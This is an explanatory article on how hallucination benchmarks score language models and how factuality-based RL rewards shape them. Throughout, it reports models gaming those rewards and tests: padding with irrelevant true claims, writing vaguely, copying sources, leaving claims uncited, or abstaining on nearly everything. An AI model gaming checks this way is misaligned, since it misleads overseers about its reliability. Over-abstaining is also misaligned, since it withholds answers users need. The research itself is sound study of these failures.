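In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. Artificial Analysis had given MiniCPM5-1B a net score of −1 when it came out in May.

Together, those two figures show that the model declined nearly every question. A rate of 1% means it answered about one question in a hundred wrongly, and with a net score of −1, it can't have answered more than about one in a hundred correctly.

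Artificial Analysis called this an honest posture. Two weeks earlier, it had tested the model's predecessor, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, which scored −85, a score that requires answering at least 85% of the questions wrongly. For someone asking a hard legal question, the newer model's "I don't know" is an improvement. But anyone who picked the newer model for its low hallucination rate would have ended up with one that could answer about 1% of the questions.

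Net score gives some protection against this, since it puts MiniCPM5-1B far below the leaders. Among weaker models, it can still favour those that rarely answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right at launch and had a hallucination rate of 26%, for a net score of about −6. That is below the −1 of MiniCPM5-1B, which answered almost nothing. Artificial Analysis found that the next model in the family, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, for a net score of −12. It attempted more questions than MiniCPM5-1B and got more right, but did worse on both net score and hallucination rate.

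There is no sign that anyone tried to win the ranking this way. The model card, *MiniCPM5 1B*, lists exercises in answering questions from memory among its reinforcement learning material, and such training could teach a small model that most of its guesses are wrong.

### What a guess earns in the overall index

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index, which gets more attention than any single test. AA-Omniscience can contribute up to 15 of the index's 100 points. A model earns 10 times its accuracy plus 5 times one minus its hallucination rate, rather than points based on its net score. On the figures above, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4.

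A model that refuses every question earns 5 points for never being wrong. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right also earns 5, because the other half are all wrong answers rather than refusals, which makes its hallucination rate 100%.

To see when the index rewards a guess, suppose that a model doesn't know the answers to a share *U* of the questions. It answers the rest correctly and abstains on all the ones it doesn't know. Ignore partly right answers. Now let it guess on a small share *x* of all the questions, with a probability *p* of being right each time:

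- Accuracy rises by *px*, which adds 10*px* points.
- The share of wrong answers rises from zero to (1 − *p*)*x*. Non-correct responses make up a share of about *U*, so the hallucination rate becomes about (1 − *p*)*x*/*U*, which costs 5(1 − *p*)*x*/*U* points.

The guess pays if 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*)/*U*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1/(1 + 2*U*)

If the model doesn't know 40% of the answers, the threshold is 1/1.8, or about 56%. Under the general formula for penalties, this equals losing 1.25 points for a wrong answer and gaining 1 for a right one.

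Oddly, the index sets a lower threshold for guessing the less a model knows. A model that knows 90% of the answers has few non-correct responses, so one wrong answer raises its rate sharply, and it should guess only when it is at least 83% sure. A model that knows 10% of the answers should guess whenever it is at least 36% sure.

The company has also changed the weights. Until June 2026 the two components counted for 6.25 points each, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *U*). The weights then changed to 8 and 4, and in September to 10 and 5.

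| Share of answers the model doesn't know | Threshold with equal weights | Threshold with accuracy weighted double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 83% |
| 40% | 71% | 56% |
| 90% | 53% | 36% |

Doubling the relative weight of accuracy made guessing more attractive at every level of knowledge. One reason to do it is that equal weights gave generous credit to models like MiniCPM5-1B, which knew almost none of the answers. Its 99% non-hallucination rate added about 6.2 points to its overall score in May, while its predecessor can't have gained more than about 1 point from that component, so abstaining added at least 5 points.

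These thresholds apply only to the first few guesses. Each right guess shrinks the pool of non-correct responses, so the next wrong one raises the rate by more. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 of 100 questions but has a 60% chance of guessing each one correctly. The first guess raises its expected score a little. The total gain stops growing after about six guesses, and after a dozen the model would have done better to abstain on all 40. To maximize the index score, a developer would therefore have the model guess only on the few questions where it was most confident. A simple penalty per wrong answer would be easier to explain and would set the same threshold for every model. The company's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey is stricter, with one material hallucination canceling all credit for a task.

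### How HalluHard checks citations

Short questions with one answer have become easy for models that can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that a version of GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. They wanted a test that would stay difficult for models with search and look more like an ordinary conversation.

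HalluHard starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions include problems from bar exams. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (more than 1,000). After the model answers, a second language model generates two follow-up user questions based on the conversation. All questions except those on programming include an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

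A language model then extracts individual statements from the answer, along with the source cited for each. It searches the web for up to five rounds, opens pages and PDFs, and compares each statement with the most relevant passages. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether that source supports the statement. A statement that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a statement that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, with a correct reference to the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but according to it the answers should not change over time, so a reader who checked only that the reference was real would miss the error.

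For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the questions in each field and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the checker looks for invented software packages, functions and installation commands. The rate for programming is the share of answers that contain at least one of these. The reported average therefore combines rates per claim with a rate per answer.

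Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking about 120 claims from ten research answers by hand. The automatic checker agreed with them on 97% of decisions about whether a source was genuine and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. The checker's result is respectable for a difficult judgement, but ten answers in one field are weak evidence that it can be trusted in law and medicine. Its errors also matter more when two models have similar hallucination rates than when one model's rate is twice the other's.

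### What web search fixes

Without search, every model in the study had an average hallucination rate above 50%. Fan and colleagues also tested two of the strongest models with search.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
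| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The model, opening questions and checker stay the same within each pair, so this is good evidence that retrieval caused most of the improvement. Search cut Claude's average rate in half and OpenAI's by more than a quarter. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in law and Claude's rose in programming, but these differences are small enough that sampling might explain them.

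The separate verdicts on sources and content show that search sharply reduced citations of made-up papers but was less effective against claims that the cited source didn't support. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

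Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. Models often found the right paper but couldn't open the PDF to read it. Claude also cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are harder to describe accurately from a search result. If the second explanation is right, part of Claude's advantage comes from using easier sources, and a specialist might prefer GPT-5.2's papers even at a higher error rate.

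Models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers later in the conversation. In programming the trend was the opposite, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. More reasoning had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% at every setting.

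A model could also game HalluHard. The extractor picks out only claims that come with a reference, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by leaving its riskier statements uncited. It could also stick to bland claims that any textbook would support. HalluHard checks the same number of claims per answer, which stops a model from gaining simply by writing less but doesn't ensure that the claims are worth making. It has no equivalent of AA-Omniscience's accuracy figure to show when a model is playing it safe.

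### Why the two tests disagree

Five models appear in the early results of both tests. The reasoning settings weren't always identical, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | HalluHard rate without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 81% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 60.0% |
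| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 85% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 61.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when AA-Omniscience launched, but one of the highest on HalluHard. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of these five on AA-Omniscience but the second lowest on HalluHard. Five models are too few to conclude much, but HalluHard results seem to follow accuracy more closely than they follow AA-Omniscience hallucination rates.

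The instructions probably account for much of this. AA-Omniscience questions require one fact, and the prompt explicitly allows the model to decline. HalluHard requires an explanation with citations, which a model without search can supply only from memory. Haiku often declines short questions, but that helps little when it has to write several paragraphs on protein kinase inhibitors. Because it has less factual knowledge than the larger models, more of what it writes is wrong.

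When Fan and colleagues put 350 short questions to some of the same models, the models abstained far more often than they did in long answers. They were also more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than questions about real but obscure ones. This is close to the comparison that *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* called for, and it suggests that models have some ability to recognise when they know nothing at all. Fan and colleagues think that a real but obscure item leaves enough trace in the training text to lead the model to guess.

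The tests also count different faults. AA-Omniscience measures factual errors. HalluHard mainly tests faithfulness to a source, which the model chooses itself, and counts a true statement attached to the wrong paper as a hallucination. AA-Omniscience is therefore more relevant to a team building a quiz assistant, and HalluHard with search switched on is more relevant to a team building a research tool. Both teams still need to test their own products.

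### Whether the scores changed the models

Artificial Analysis hoped to influence developers with its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which made the same case against accuracy-only scoring as Kalai and colleagues. The company also released its 600 public questions to help laboratories build more reliable models.

The best evidence of a change comes from Google's models. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, and by November Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon had rates of 11% and 4%. The new version of the test is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because Claude Fable 5.1's rate was roughly 73% on the old version and 69% on the new one. Greater knowledge doesn't explain it either, since Carbon's accuracy was only about five points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Carbon abstains where the older model guessed, so Google almost certainly changed how it trained or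 instructed its models.

The reason for the fall is much harder to identify. It came after Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its overall index, but also after OpenAI's preprint on guessing, and Google had customers who disliked false answers long before either. Any of these could have led Google to the same decision.

Other developers' results don't follow a clear pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku had its low hallucination rate before the leaderboard existed. The MiniCPM family's score rose from −85 to −1 in two weeks, too soon for the first published score to have prompted the training behind the second. GPT-5.5 came out months after hallucination began to count in the index and still had a rate of 86%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 94%. Anthropic's rate rose from 48% for Fable 5 in June to roughly 73% for Fable 5.1 in September, although the company changed its grading model in between. If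 the leaderboard did put pressure on developers to make their models abstain, several resisted it or had other priorities.

The rise in the top net score on the original test, from 4.8 to 44, is also weak evidence that developers responded to the penalty. Fable 5.1 scored 43 on that version, answering 67% of questions correctly and 24% incorrectly. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus at launch, it gave 31 more right answers per hundred questions and only 7 fewer wrong ones. Most of that gain came from broader knowledge, which developers were pursuing anyway and every accuracy benchmark already rewarded.

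For a firmer answer, a developer would have to say what it had trained for, or train two copies of a model identically except that false statements lowered the reward for only one.

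## Training models on a factuality score

Several research groups have used a factuality test as the reward for reinforcement learning and compared the trained model with a copy of the same open model trained on a different reward. False statements usually fell sharply. But the models also learned to raise their scores by writing less, being vague and straying from the question, and in much of the later work researchers try to prevent this.

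### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A short factual question has one right answer to compare with. A biography doesn't, so researchers score it in pieces. FActScore, a method from 2023, set the pattern:

- A language model splits the answer into claims that each state a single fact. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two, the place and the year.
- A search tool fetches documents that bear on each claim.
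- A language model compares each claim with the documents and marks it as supported or unsupported.
- The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Researchers call this factual precision.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how later scoring methods differ from FActScore, whose way of extracting claims works only for biographies. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and drops the relevance check, which its developers thought removed too many good claims.

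Reinforcement learning needs thousands of these scores, but VeriScore took about two minutes to score each answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They did not have people check the verdicts, because checking a long answer by hand costs about $4.

### Why two claims can beat twenty

A model that writes 20 claims about a person and gets 16 right has a precision of 0.80. If it writes only two safe claims, such as the person's nationality and profession, and gets both right, its precision is 1.00. A model trained to raise precision can therefore do so by leaving out most of what the user wanted to know.

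Meta's researchers saw this trade-off even without reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned a model on the most precise one. Precision rose by 11 points, but the number of correct facts per answer fell by a quarter.

Rewarding the number of correct facts as well doesn't solve the problem. A model could recite the same accurate encyclopaedia article in reply to every question and score well on both measures. In an early experiment, a model did something similar. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

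### Meta's reward for detail and relevance

The Meta team's reward has three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and relevance contribute to the score. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

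The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also gives longer answers a higher score when precision is equal. The answer with 16 right claims out of 20 now scores 16/21, or 0.76, and the answer with two safe claims scores 2/3, or 0.67. An answer with five safe claims would still score higher than both, at 5/6, or 0.83.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on about 4,000 synthetic questions. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They then tested the model on six sets of questions that call for long answers, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

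| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fixed pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
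| GRPO, all three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail, but not for relevance, had the highest precision and the least popular answers. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Training on precision alone made answers less relevant but not shorter, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator.

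The team's main result comes from a version that gives detail zero weight and rewards only precision and relevance. This version cut unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.8. The GRPO versions differ only in the reward, so this is good evidence that the wording of the objective matters, and a team that looked only at precision would have picked the wrong model.

### One contradiction and the score is zero

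Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler design. (This is a different Chen, at the University of Washington.) A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages that the researchers collected in advance. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

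The check is stricter than VeriScore in that a single error cancels all credit, so adding safe filler can't make up for it. But it is more lenient in that a false detail passes if none of the retrieved pages covers it.

The team trained two open reasoning models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and compared several methods. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a language model pick the better of two answers. The results for the larger model follow.

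| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims, as a share of claims in long answers | Wrong answers, as a share of short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL on a judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
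| RL on the binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training models on a judge's rating of overall quality made their long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A vague objective such as "write a good answer" evidently doesn't cover factuality.

The VeriScore version lost over 12 points on AlpacaEval because it learned to write bland, high-level text. The description of this baseline doesn't mention Meta's relevance term, and Meta's model also became less popular when trained without it. The comparison therefore shows that the binary reward beats precision alone, but not that it beats Meta's full design.

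In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 false claims per biography and almost no true ones. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the published figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18% and wrong ones from 71% to 27%, while abstentions rose from 8% to 55%.

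These results are better than one would expect from the reward alone, since a model that only maximized this reward would never answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. A guess earns 1 only when it's right, and each extra claim in a long answer is another chance to lose the whole reward.

A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, prevents that. The penalty grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour, so the model drops its wrong answers, which reduce its reward, and mostly keeps its right ones. When the researchers set the penalty too low in one set of runs, the model began to write short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty stopped this. They also ended training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so these other evals limited how much general ability the model could lose while it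 was trained on factuality.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when training will make a model stop attempting answers. Suppose the reward is *b* for a response that nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and *r* for an answer that passes a check, which happens with probability *p*. Training should preserve the attempts if *pr* is greater than *b*. The paper tests this in seven settings, including one where a small model could abstain on school mathematics. No run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model no longer attempting answers, but in six of the settings, runs with *pr* far enough below *b* did. The binary retrieval-augmented reward gives "I don't know" the same reward as an answer that passes, so *pr* is below *b* whenever the model is less than certain to pass.

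Too large a reward for the checked answer also causes errors. In a version where models had to find bugs in programs, a reward of three times the break-even rate led two models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

### Charging for each claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies the confidence threshold to individual claims. It gives each correct claim one point and deducts a fixed penalty, *ε*, for every claim, correct or not. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being correct changes the expected reward by *p* − *ε*, so a model gains by including the claim only if *p* is greater than *ε*. Without the penalty, a model would gain by adding claims however doubtful they were. Answers must also pass separate checks, including one for relevance, or they score −1.

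The example above shows how differently these designs score the same answers. The penalty is set at 0.5 for illustration, and Meta's reward is shown without the relevance bonus.

| Reward | 20 claims, 16 right | 2 claims, both right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Meta's reward, no weight on detail | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Binary, if the evidence exposes the errors | 0 | 1 | 1 |
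| Charge of 0.5 per claim | 6 | 1 | 0 at most |

The best row depends on the purpose. Four false statements are tolerable in a first draft that an editor will check, but not in a list of drug interactions.

Two other papers address further loopholes. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, groups claims that mean the same thing and counts each group once, so that repetition doesn't distort the score. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) observes that claim checks score only what the model said, not what it should have said. It adds a checklist for each question, listing the information a full answer would contain. This seems the most direct remedy for evasive answers, though someone has to write the checklists.

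Models can also exploit a reward for faithfulness to a source document by copying sentences from it, because the document is certain to support them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models do this, and that common defences only lead them to a different exploit. The copied answers contain no hallucinations, but a user who asked for an explanation gets an extract from the document instead.

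### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the net score (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong one) to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents.

For comparison, they trained second copies with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The two copies' training differs only in how the reward treats abstention, so this is close to the ideal experiment. The Llama figures are shares of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

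| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Abstention scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Abstention scored as zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, scoring abstention as zero instead of as an error reduced wrong answers by 43 per hundred questions and right answers by about 6. With documents, it reduced wrong answers by 29 and right answers by 8. For this model, retrieval alone raised the share of right answers by nearly 6 points but left the share of wrong answers about the same, because the model abstained less.

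Abstention vanished under the harsher reward because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If every other answer is wrong, "I don't know" scores the same as the rest, so training doesn't encourage it. If one answer is right, "I don't know" scores below average, so training discourages it. Training under this reward can therefore only make abstention rarer. If abstention scores zero instead, it scores above the wrong answers in the first case but still below the right answer in the second.

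Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering pays when *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than *a*, which puts the confidence threshold at (1 + *a*)/2. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
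| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Models abstained more with each step. Models that were only given a scoring rule in the prompt responded to it much less reliably, so the same specification appears to work better as a reward than as an instruction. The team concludes that zero is the best setting, but it compared the settings by net score, which also counts an abstention as zero. A user with different priorities, such as a hospital, might prefer the setting in the third row.

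The trained model seems to have learned to abstain selectively. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which it hadn't trained on, it abstained on only 2.7% of questions and got slightly more right than before training. An older method fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it consistently gets wrong. A model trained that way abstained on 91% of the same problems.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

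In the fourth design, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 that the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. This gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong.

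If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With a 60% chance, it scores 0.36 on average by saying 60%, 0.27 by saying 90% and 0.20 by saying 100%. A model that states its true chance scores *p*² on average, which increases with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

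Small changes to the score can remove that second property. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, has the same flaw even with the point for correctness. Under that score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average. An honest answer scores higher than the deliberately wrong one only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

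The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. It measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
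| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Accuracy hardly fell. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Even with the reward, the calibration error on unfamiliar tests is 0.21, which is large.

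RLCR doesn't itself remove false answers. The model was still wrong on 38% of HotpotQA questions, but it gave a confidence score with each answer. Someone still has to use that score, for instance by withholding answers below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows how RLCR's rewards relate to such thresholds. Suppose that at threshold *t* a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, which gives the same incentives as an open rubric. If the model answers whenever its confidence *q* is at least *t*, the total over all thresholds is *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. These totals are exactly half the RLCR rewards, so RLCR trains a model for every threshold at once.

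A later attempt to use the method failed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this is weak evidence against RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason. The algorithm learns only from confidence values that the model produces. If a model nearly always gives 90% as its confidence, there are few examples of 50% to reward.

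### The hallucination tax

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested how this training affects a model's tendency to respond that a question has no answer.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition problems so that they were unanswerable. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the original's condition that the numbers start at 1. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

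All four models the researchers trained became less likely to refuse unanswerable problems, a loss they call the hallucination tax. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding refusal on those, reversed most of the drop in refusals. Refusals on the same word problems rose to between 79% and 85% for the three larger models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by 5 points or less in most tests, and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

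The three larger models also refused between 70% and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, although they had trained only on mathematics. This is encouraging, but all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have done just as well. The fix also leaves models with an incentive to guess on hard questions that do have an answer, because refusing those still earns no reward.

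Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the tax depends on whether the model has documents to draw on. When they scored abstention as an error and provided no documents, the share of wrong answers rose for both Qwen and Llama. With documents, it rose for Qwen but fell for Llama, which had become much better at finding answers in them.

Finished reasoning models show a similar pattern. The Meta team found that DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7% on long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was 13 points below its counterpart. The team suspects that training on mathematics and code caused the lower precision, but the reasoning models also differ from their counterparts in other ways. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes adding a score for the factuality of each reasoning step to the reward for the final answer.

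The best-known case is OpenAI's o3. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gave results on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people. o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, about twice the 16% of the older o1, and the smaller o4-mini had a rate of 48% (Willison, 2025). Accuracy was 59% for o3, 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini.

OpenAI defined the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% and o3 on 8%. Then o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones, as one would expect from a model that had learned to guess. But OpenAI changed more than the reward between the two models, so we can't tell from these figures whether reinforcement learning was the cause. Willison doubted that the figures deserved so many headlines, since OpenAI had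 shared so little about the test. OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA, so the rise in hallucination was not a permanent feature of reasoning models.

### Reruns by an independent team

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods for training models to be factual, including Meta's, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same four tests. Apart from two results on long answers, no method did significantly better than the original model.

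This is weaker evidence against Meta's result than it may seem, because the rerun used a tenth of the published training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general questions, while the number of correct claims fell slightly. Amatya and colleagues say that this tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method. The University of Washington team greatly reduced false claims in a full training run on a different model, using a VeriScore reward.

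The rerun is better evidence about gaming the reward. The model trained with Meta's reward included true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Its published model declined most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose largely because the scoring excluded refusals. A third method, FAITH, used short reference answers for training, and its model gave one-word replies when asked for long answers.

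Like the rewards, the tests used to measure progress give credit for true claims even when they are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed such claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger models may judge their own uncertainty better. In one rerun, of a method called FLAME, Amatya and colleagues trained models with 70 billion parameters and got higher factual precision on biographies than the original paper, 54.2% against 47.9%. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, because a judge preferred the factuality-trained model's answers to those of a model with ordinary training 51% of the time. In the rerun, the judge preferred them only 38% of the time.

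## OpenAI's tests built from ChatGPT conversations

The training experiments changed only the reward, whereas a company releasing a new chatbot usually changes many things at once. But OpenAI can test each model on the sort of conversations its customers have, and it published results from such tests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Reported error rates have fallen considerably since then, although OpenAI has also changed the tests and keeps most of the details private.

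### Ordinary conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". It doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how OpenAI chose them. The models being tested could search the web. A language model, also with web access, then extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors.

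The GPT-5 family includes gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers and replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results for all four models. The last column below is an estimate calculated from the others.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per 100 responses |
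|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 112 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 101 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 63 |

Replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking removed about 78 wrong claims and 50 correct ones per hundred responses. That is a large improvement, although o3 was a weak baseline, given its poor results on PersonQA.

The faster model's improvement is less impressive. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-5-main removed about 38 wrong claims per hundred responses but also about 90 correct ones, a loss that the error rates alone don't show. Some of those correct claims may have been padding. If all of them were useful, the change is worthwhile only if a wrong claim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

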